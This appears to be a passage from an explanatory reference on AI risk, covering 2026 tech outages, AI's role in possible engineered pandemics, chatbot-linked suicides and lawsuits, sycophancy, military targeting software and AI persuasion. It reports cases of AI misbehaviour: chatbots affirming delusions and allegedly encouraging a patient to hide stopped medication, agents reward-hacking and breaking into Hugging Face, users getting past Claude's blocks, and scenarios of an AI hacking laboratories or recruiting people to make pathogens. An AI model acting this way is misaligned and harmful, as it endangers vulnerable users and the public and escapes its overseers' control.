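The November 2026 outages that hit Microsoft, air traffic control, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase also reached Apple and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Mullin repeated a theory that AI was rewriting programs faster than older systems could cope with. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that some people in the United States and Britain panic-bought generators and emergency supplies.

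Investigators found ordinary faults instead. Microsoft traced its capacity problem to a software bug, a temporary shortage of servers and rerouted traffic. At one point, more than 80 per cent of servers in the affected part of its network were unavailable, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the "Cyberapocalypse" on November 17*.

AI may have played a less direct part in some of the outages. It now finds security flaws so quickly that companies struggle to fix them all safely. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages at the NSA and the banks to badly installed fixes.

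The evidence of a link to AI is strongest for the NSA's outage. HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed that outage on repairs to PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped find serious flaws. JPMorgan said only that it had a software bug, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

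About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the air traffic system failed, and all of them landed safely. Some radio and radar channels still worked, and controllers could safely keep other planes on the ground. An intensive care unit has no safe way to stop its work, so the same number of hours without computers could do much more harm in a hospital.

### Repairing faster, or working by hand

The outages show the risk of repairing flaws faster, which is otherwise an obvious defence because attackers leave little time. In August, a campaign against the print-management software PaperCut hit hundreds of organisations and began only four days after the company disclosed the flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. The attackers had probably used AI. Google, which sells AI security tools, argues that people cannot keep up and that AI should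 install fixes automatically.

An automatic fix could kill someone if it crashes a hospital's drug-ordering system. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the disruption is still worth it, just as it is worth closing a cracked bridge before it collapses. He expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as companies deal with the underlying weaknesses. That seems plausible for software that somebody still maintains, but many industrial controllers are decades old and their owners can rarely stop them for repairs.

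Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, relies less on speed. On 28 July, just after the attacks in Minnesota, American, Australian, British and Canadian agencies advised operators to plan how to isolate their most important control systems from other networks and keep them running. The freezer attacks offer some support for managing connections centrally. All the affected ICA shops had connected their refrigeration outside the company's central network, and the company's main computer systems were unharmed. But operators often connect equipment to the internet so that a contractor can adjust it remotely, and small utilities may not be able to afford another arrangement.

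Running the equipment by hand has the best record. Staff in Minnesota switched to manual controls and kept the water safe. Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its water systems, and an official said all were operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours.

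All of this required people who knew the equipment and could reach it. If companies automate their jobs, as Cotra expects, there will be fewer such people each year, and those who remain will have less practice. An infrastructure failure could therefore become deadlier as AI approaches physical independence, well before machines could repair the damage without human help.

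## Could AI contribute to an engineered pandemic before it is independent?

An engineered pandemic is the leading candidate for a catastrophe in which AI plays a part while it still depends on people. A contagious disease can keep spreading for as long as infected people meet others, whereas a power cut stops spreading once engineers isolate the fault. The pathogen copies itself inside its victims, so neither the AI nor anyone using it needs robots, chip factories or a second copy of the model.

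Suppose ten people catch a disease, each infected person passes it to two others, and each round of infection takes five days. The twentieth round, 100 days later, would infect more than 10 million people. Escaped copies of an AI could also keep doubling, but every copy would need a computer that somebody could switch off. Switching off every data centre would not stop an epidemic that had already begun.

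The World Health Organization links about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 to the Covid-19 pandemic, about 5,000 times the toll of Hurricane Maria. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that defenders start at a disadvantage because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge populations very quickly. He worries about biology more than any other destructive misuse of AI, including cyberattacks, which he thinks are much less likely to kill people.

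### Smith's hundred viruses

On Noahpinion, Smith thinks it would be fairly hard to wipe out humanity by hunting people down with robots and a little easier by starving them, but that killing them with engineered viruses "would not actually be very hard."

His scenario is set in a near future in which robots do the work in virology laboratories and AI designs viruses by simulation. A terrorist removes the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art model and has it design a hundred viruses, each far more contagious than Covid and fatal to 90 per cent of the people it infects. The AI then hacks into laboratories around the world, which make and release the viruses.

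This scenario would require automated laboratories, but not automated mines or power stations. Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from laboratory work, as it is already removing them from programming, because full automation would be faster. He isn't a biologist, and he says he doesn't know whether the scenario is possible. It assumes that simulated viruses would work as designed without any testing and that many laboratories would make them without anyone noticing, neither of which is true today.

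But a pandemic could be catastrophic without a hundred viruses or a 90 per cent death rate. A disease that infected a quarter of the world's people and killed one in 200 of those infected would kill about 10 million.

### What each kind of attacker would need

AI could contribute to a pandemic by helping a novice, by helping experts or a state, or by acting on an aim of its own.

| Attacker | Already has | Still needs |
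|---|---|---|
| A novice | A motive | Knowledge, practical skill, materials and a laboratory |
| Experts or a state | Trained staff and laboratories | A reason to risk a pandemic, and perhaps designs beyond their own ability |
| A misaligned AI | Knowledge | An aim that leads it to cause a pandemic, and people or machines to do the physical work |

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the pathogen, and release it. A novice would need help with almost all of this, which is why most research on the danger measures how much AI helps novices.

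Experts need much less help. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI amplifies the expertise they already have, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises a Guardian report. Specialists quoted there see organisations that already have laboratories as the more immediate risk. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some of the researchers found ways around the model's restrictions after it blocked their first requests. The researchers' intentions are unclear, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for future pandemics.

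A state usually has good reason not to release a contagious pathogen, because the disease could spread to its own people. The danger from a state programme may therefore come as much from an accident as from a deliberate attack.

A misaligned AI would have to get someone else to do the laboratory work. Smith quotes a 2022 scenario in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering biological materials online and bribing or persuading a person who didn't know the client was an AI to combine them. Yudkowsky's AI was building microscopic machines, but Smith thinks a virus would be easier to make. The AI might also break into an automated laboratory, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though that attack reached only data.

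Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. It also describes how an agent with a broad research goal, access to laboratory tools and little supervision might take a dangerous step that nobody asked for, without wanting to kill anyone. Even an AI with an interest in keeping its human workers alive could kill people by misjudging an experiment.

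### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

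The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that simulated parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. Participants had to work out the methods for themselves, and the staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

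The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI did seem to help with some of the work. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. It was also more likely to complete each of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, except one. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

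The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

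Even success at all three core tasks would not have shown that someone could make a weapon. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to find a supplier or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not work on the problem at home. An actual attacker could take longer and get help from other people.

### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

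AI had already outscored specialists on written tests when the trial began. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks hard questions about what went wrong in an experiment. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial adds that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts.

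Novices can also do much better on such tests when they have AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The comparison with experts may favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The 95 per cent interval for the gain over novices without AI, from 2.63 to 6.87, lies entirely above the interval from the laboratory trial.

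Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions and include the relevant details in the correct technical terms, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models even on tasks that required no laboratory work.

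Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models could interpret photographs of an experiment, but 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded one.

In a study for RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models could correct the advice even if users learned nothing new. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models do give more accurate advice.

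Small differences in reliability compound over a long project. If a project has ten steps and a person has an 80 per cent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all ten is about 11 per cent. Raising the chance at each step to 90 per cent would more than triple this, to about 35 per cent. These figures are invented and assume no second attempts, but they show how a model could do very well on a test and still leave most novices unable to finish the project, and how a fairly modest improvement could later make a large difference.

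### Newer models and the developers' thresholds

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either Beam, the company's open-weight model, or a rival open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. This is weak evidence because the trial mainly compared the two models with each other, one unusual result affected the outcome, and nobody tested the plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

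AI continues to improve rapidly on computer-based tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading AI agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

There is less evidence about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that they may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In 2026, Anthropic gave 33 PhD-level biologists a written exercise. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. METR's post calls for researchers to start designing trials with experts now, and warns that these will be harder to run than trials with novices.

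AI companies must make decisions about their models before such trials finish. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached the first but not the second. It said its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could still significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI rates its leading models "High" for biological risk as a precaution and applies stricter safeguards to them. It has not shown that a novice could succeed with their help, but it cannot rule out that they would seriously help one.

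Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The Active Site trial's interval for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two results may not conflict, because Anthropic measured different tasks.

These thresholds have less effect once a model's weights are public. RAND tested several open-weight models and found them about as capable as the leading commercial ones. Removing their safeguards was cheap, and Guerra described it as "pretty trivial."

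### Is practical skill a lasting barrier?

People who doubt that AI could help novices start a pandemic most often point to novices' lack of laboratory skill. More than 90 per cent of participants in the trial failed to complete the core tasks, even with equipment and materials provided, which supports this argument.

In October 2026 the SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argued against relying on this barrier in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They write that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. One of the trial's results gives them some support. The researchers had expected novices to struggle to grow living cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a teacher, but 55 per cent of those without AI succeeded. But the other core tasks were much harder, so this result does not show that a novice could complete a whole project.

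Physical experiments are a barrier even for highly skilled people. AI can propose a change to a pathogen in seconds, but someone has to make the pathogen and test whether it behaves as predicted. This takes time, costs money and gives others a chance to notice. The barrier is higher for a new pathogen, like those in Smith's scenario, than for one that scientists have already studied. Laboratory robots could make the work faster and reduce the skill required, but they would also leave records of every order and experiment that the laboratory's owner could check for misuse.

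### Would anyone capable want to do it?

Very few people want to start a pandemic, and those who could are probably even less likely to want to. Amodei describes someone with the ability as typically a highly educated biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions. An American biodefence researcher appears to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and a Japanese cult killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995. But neither used a disease that spreads from person to person, and Amodei thinks doing so was beyond even their abilities.

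He fears that AI will give the skills of a specialist to people who have the motive but not the training. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 100 million would start a pandemic if they could, which is 80 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would rise to 0.8, and even a tiny share of willing attackers could become a serious problem. That would require a hundredfold increase in the number of skilled people, far more than anything the trial found.

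Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI in this way might not want to. A violent person may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and may prefer an attack that is quicker, hits a chosen target and doesn't risk infecting the attacker. He thinks attacks probably would not begin as soon as they became widely possible. But he considers this reluctance "very flimsy protection", because some terrorists spend years preparing and only one would have to succeed.

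### Can suppliers stop an attack?

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for parts of dangerous pathogens, which could stop an attacker whatever advice an AI had given. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that contained genetic material from a deadly virus. When he wrote his essay, American law did not require this screening.

The United States has imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise," according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* in November 2026. Buyers could still turn to suppliers in other countries, and a state with its own laboratories might not need a supplier at all.

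RAND therefore recommends several layers of defence. Governments and companies would restrict access to dangerous information, screen orders for materials, watch for early signs of misuse, and get better at responding to an attack and tracing who was responsible. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

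### How likely do forecasters think it is?

Two surveys have tried to estimate the danger. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 specialists and successful forecasters a similar question before the results of the novice trial came out, and 65 of them answered again afterwards. Its question also covered accidents, such as laboratory leaks, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.

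| Survey | Condition | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with stronger AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |
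| Parry and colleagues | After the novice trial | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A later trial finds that AI makes novices five times as successful | 0.7% |

By April 2025, o3 had matched the top virologists, which met the condition for the 1.5 per cent forecast. Most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now five times their baseline. But the novice trial showed that novices can have little success in the laboratory even with an AI that scores highly on tests, which the experts may not have expected. Forecasters in the second survey had predicted that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

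The lower estimate of 0.2 per cent is therefore probably a better guide to the risk from mid-2025 models, but it may be too low for 2026 models, which give better advice. If the yearly risk stayed the same for a decade, a 0.2 per cent chance would add up to about 2 per cent, and a 1.5 per cent chance to about 14 per cent. Cotra thinks AI could take roughly that long to become self-sufficient.

These figures are for events that kill 100,000 people, a hundredth of the ten million deaths that define a catastrophe in this reference, so they don't give the probability of a catastrophe. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a fairly complex virus and also helped significantly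 with planning an attack. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If that figure refers to the increase in risk, the average epidemic in the model would kill about 2 million people. Some would be far worse, but the model suggests that many human-caused epidemics would kill fewer than ten million. GovAI stresses that all such estimates are highly uncertain.

### From ten million deaths to extinction

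A pandemic a hundred times deadlier than the threshold for a catastrophe would kill a billion people and leave seven billion alive. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach everyone, including people trying to avoid it.

Vermeer's team at RAND began its 2025 analysis with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Disease was one of the hardest cases to dismiss. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that it would probably be possible to design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. The main limitation was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would need another way to infect or kill them.

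Several Pacific island nations kept Covid-19 out for more than a year by closing their borders. A disease that spread widely before anyone noticed would give people less warning, but some remote settlements would probably still escape it. Only an AI that no longer depended on people could reach them. An AI that a terrorist used in the next few years would lose its electricity and technicians as society collapsed.

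Smith's scenario therefore explains more convincingly how civilisation could end than how the whole species could. Extinction before AI becomes independent would require the pathogens to reach every isolated group without further help, or the survivors to be too few and scattered to recover. Neither Smith nor Vermeer estimates how likely that is.

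## Have AI systems already contributed to deaths by influencing people's decisions?

AI can contribute to a death by influencing the decision of a distressed teenager, a patient thinking of stopping a treatment or an officer approving an air strike. It has almost certainly done so in war, because armies have used software to help choose whom and what to bomb. Chatbots have probably contributed to some suicides and killings too, but families' claims about particular deaths remain unproven in court.

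### The chatbot cases

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that it had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

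Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case, but a federal judge disagreed, according to the Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle this case and four others, so no jury will decide what part the chatbot played. They did not disclose the terms, and The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that the companies admitted no liability.

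The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, negligence and product liability (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued use before his safety.

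OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Neither point rules out that ChatGPT contributed, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line many times and still do harm in its other replies, and someone already at risk may be easier to harm.

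Other families say the user had no such history. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, sued OpenAI in October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that police investigators found no mental illness or family conflict and named his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor.

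Some of the deaths linked to AI systems were killings. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. His alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed both cases to continue in April 2026 because whether ChatGPT caused her death is a separate question from whether it caused his.

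Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop her medication, encouraged her to hide this from her doctors and reassured her about her symptoms. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a recognised complication of the condition, according to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*. Such deaths also occur among people who take their medication, so showing that the advice was bad would not establish that it caused her death.

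### Shootings and the duty to warn

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Victims and their families claim that OpenAI's software had flagged her account for planning gun violence about eight months earlier, and that the company's leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for not reporting the account. Another executive denied that those who made the decision had failed to prioritise safety.

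The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, OpenAI has refused to show the province the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Without them, the public cannot tell whether ChatGPT encouraged the attack, helped to plan it or had little effect on a plan she had already made. OpenAI's failure to warn the police was a human decision, separate from any influence the chatbot may have had on her.

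OpenAI is also trying to end several suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court agrees, the suits could end without a decision on what ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

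### Where the litigation stands

By the end of 2025 there were at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, and seven of the users involved had died by suicide (Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026)). In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve of the ChatGPT cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists both the Raine case and the one brought for Adams's estate.

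There were about two dozen such suits by July. According to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years. The judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers now advertise for clients and families have heard of the earlier cases, so deaths have not necessarily risen at the same rate as suits.

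On 14 October, eight US states filed their own suits accusing OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of misleading people about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the allegations have not been established in court. Because the states rely largely on consumer protection law, they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

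The private suits do have to address causation. Transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have lived if it had written something else. German prosecutors ran into the same problem when they investigated the death of the woman whose ambulance was diverted from a hacked hospital.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, the total OpenAI announced the same month the paper was published.

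| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people were already in distress when they opened it, and some opened it for that reason. OpenAI also warns that its detection methods wrongly flag some people, the categories overlap, and the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

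Even a perfect count of deaths among users would not show how many deaths chatbots had caused or prevented. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of any 800 million people would die by suicide in a year. If ChatGPT had that many users and raised their suicide rate by 1 per cent, it would be responsible for about 720 extra deaths a year, while a 1 per cent reduction would prevent the same number. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either possibility, because deaths that ChatGPT prevented would not lead to lawsuits.

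To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare users with people of the same age, sex, country and mental health who did not use a chatbot. Even then, this would be difficult because loneliness might lead people both to use chatbots heavily and to become suicidal. It would be better to compare similar users who happened to get different versions of a model. Suicide is rare enough that such a study would need millions of people, along with access to both chat records and death records.

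### Evidence that chatbots help

There is some experimental evidence that therapy chatbots can help people. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the rest waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among depressed participants who used Therabot, more than in the waiting group.

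This result is encouraging, but staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard most ChatGPT users don't have. The trial was also far too small to measure any effect on suicide.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Like the lawsuits, these reports have no comparison group, and the students may have been wrong about what helped them. But they are a reason not to assume that the overall effect is harmful.

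### Trained to agree

The states' claim that ChatGPT is too agreeable has a plausible technical basis. Developers usually train a chatbot partly by having people rate or compare its answers, then making the kinds of answer they prefer more common. People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot may encourage a user's delusion just as it would a good business idea.

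In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model involved in several of the lawsuits, because the update had made the model too eager to please. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy.

Two studies from 2026, described in Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, add experimental evidence, although neither observed a suicide or a killing. One, in *Science*, found that 11 AI models endorsed a user's position 49 per cent more often than people did. In its experiments with 2,405 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a disagreement. The other, in *Nature*, found that training five models to sound warmer made them worse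 on medical knowledge and more likely to endorse false beliefs.

Long conversations may make the problem worse. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that its filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

Safety training can change this behaviour. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. But the test did not measure whether anyone was safer. OpenAI also wrote the standard for an acceptable reply, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

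Whether sycophancy counts as misalignment depends on what the developer intended. OpenAI instructs its models, in its published rules, not to affirm baseless beliefs that may be connected to mental distress. A model that does so anyway has learned something its developer did not want, which is a mild form of misalignment as this reference defines it. OpenAI's agents in July had similarly learned habits that their training rewarded by mistake. The Raines, however, allege that OpenAI knowingly prioritized continued use. If so, the model was doing roughly what the company had trained it to do, and the fault lay with the company's aims.

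On either account, there is no evidence that the chatbots had the goal of killing anyone or a plan that required anyone's death. So even if an AI had reason to keep people alive to maintain its hardware, that would not have protected any of these users. The Wan case is closer to an accident if her parents are right, and the shootings would be misuse.

### Who chose the targets?

AI's clearest involvement in large numbers of deaths is in war. For *Lavender*, published by +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software of that name, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that error rate applied to the whole list,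 about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants, describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is more about how much work people did before acting on the software's output than about whether the software existed.

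Software can also let an army find targets faster than its analysts could alone. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said another system produced 100 targets a day during fighting in Gaza in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

The United States has confirmed a more limited use. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the software's suggestions. She also said that in an exercise, a separate program for recommending weapons and the order of attack had often performed worse than people.

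In both countries, people authorised the strikes. Abraham's sources said that Israeli commanders also decided to bomb suspected militants at home and to accept the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant. Lavender did not make these decisions, which may have affected the number of deaths more than its errors did.

AI very probably contributed to many of the more than 70,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry has counted in the war, but it is impossible to say how many. No public record identifies the strikes that began with a software recommendation, and no one can know which buildings the military would have bombed without the software. The systems did a job that the military had given them, so they were not misaligned or rogue.

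### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Officers could reject Lavender's suggestions and chatbot users can close the window, so it matters how far AI can change people's minds. Researchers can measure this directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations.

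In the first three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best won up to £1,000.

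| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters did not improve significantly after practising against the AI. But the AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it writes, since it normally wrote 294 words at a time and the debaters wrote 54. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

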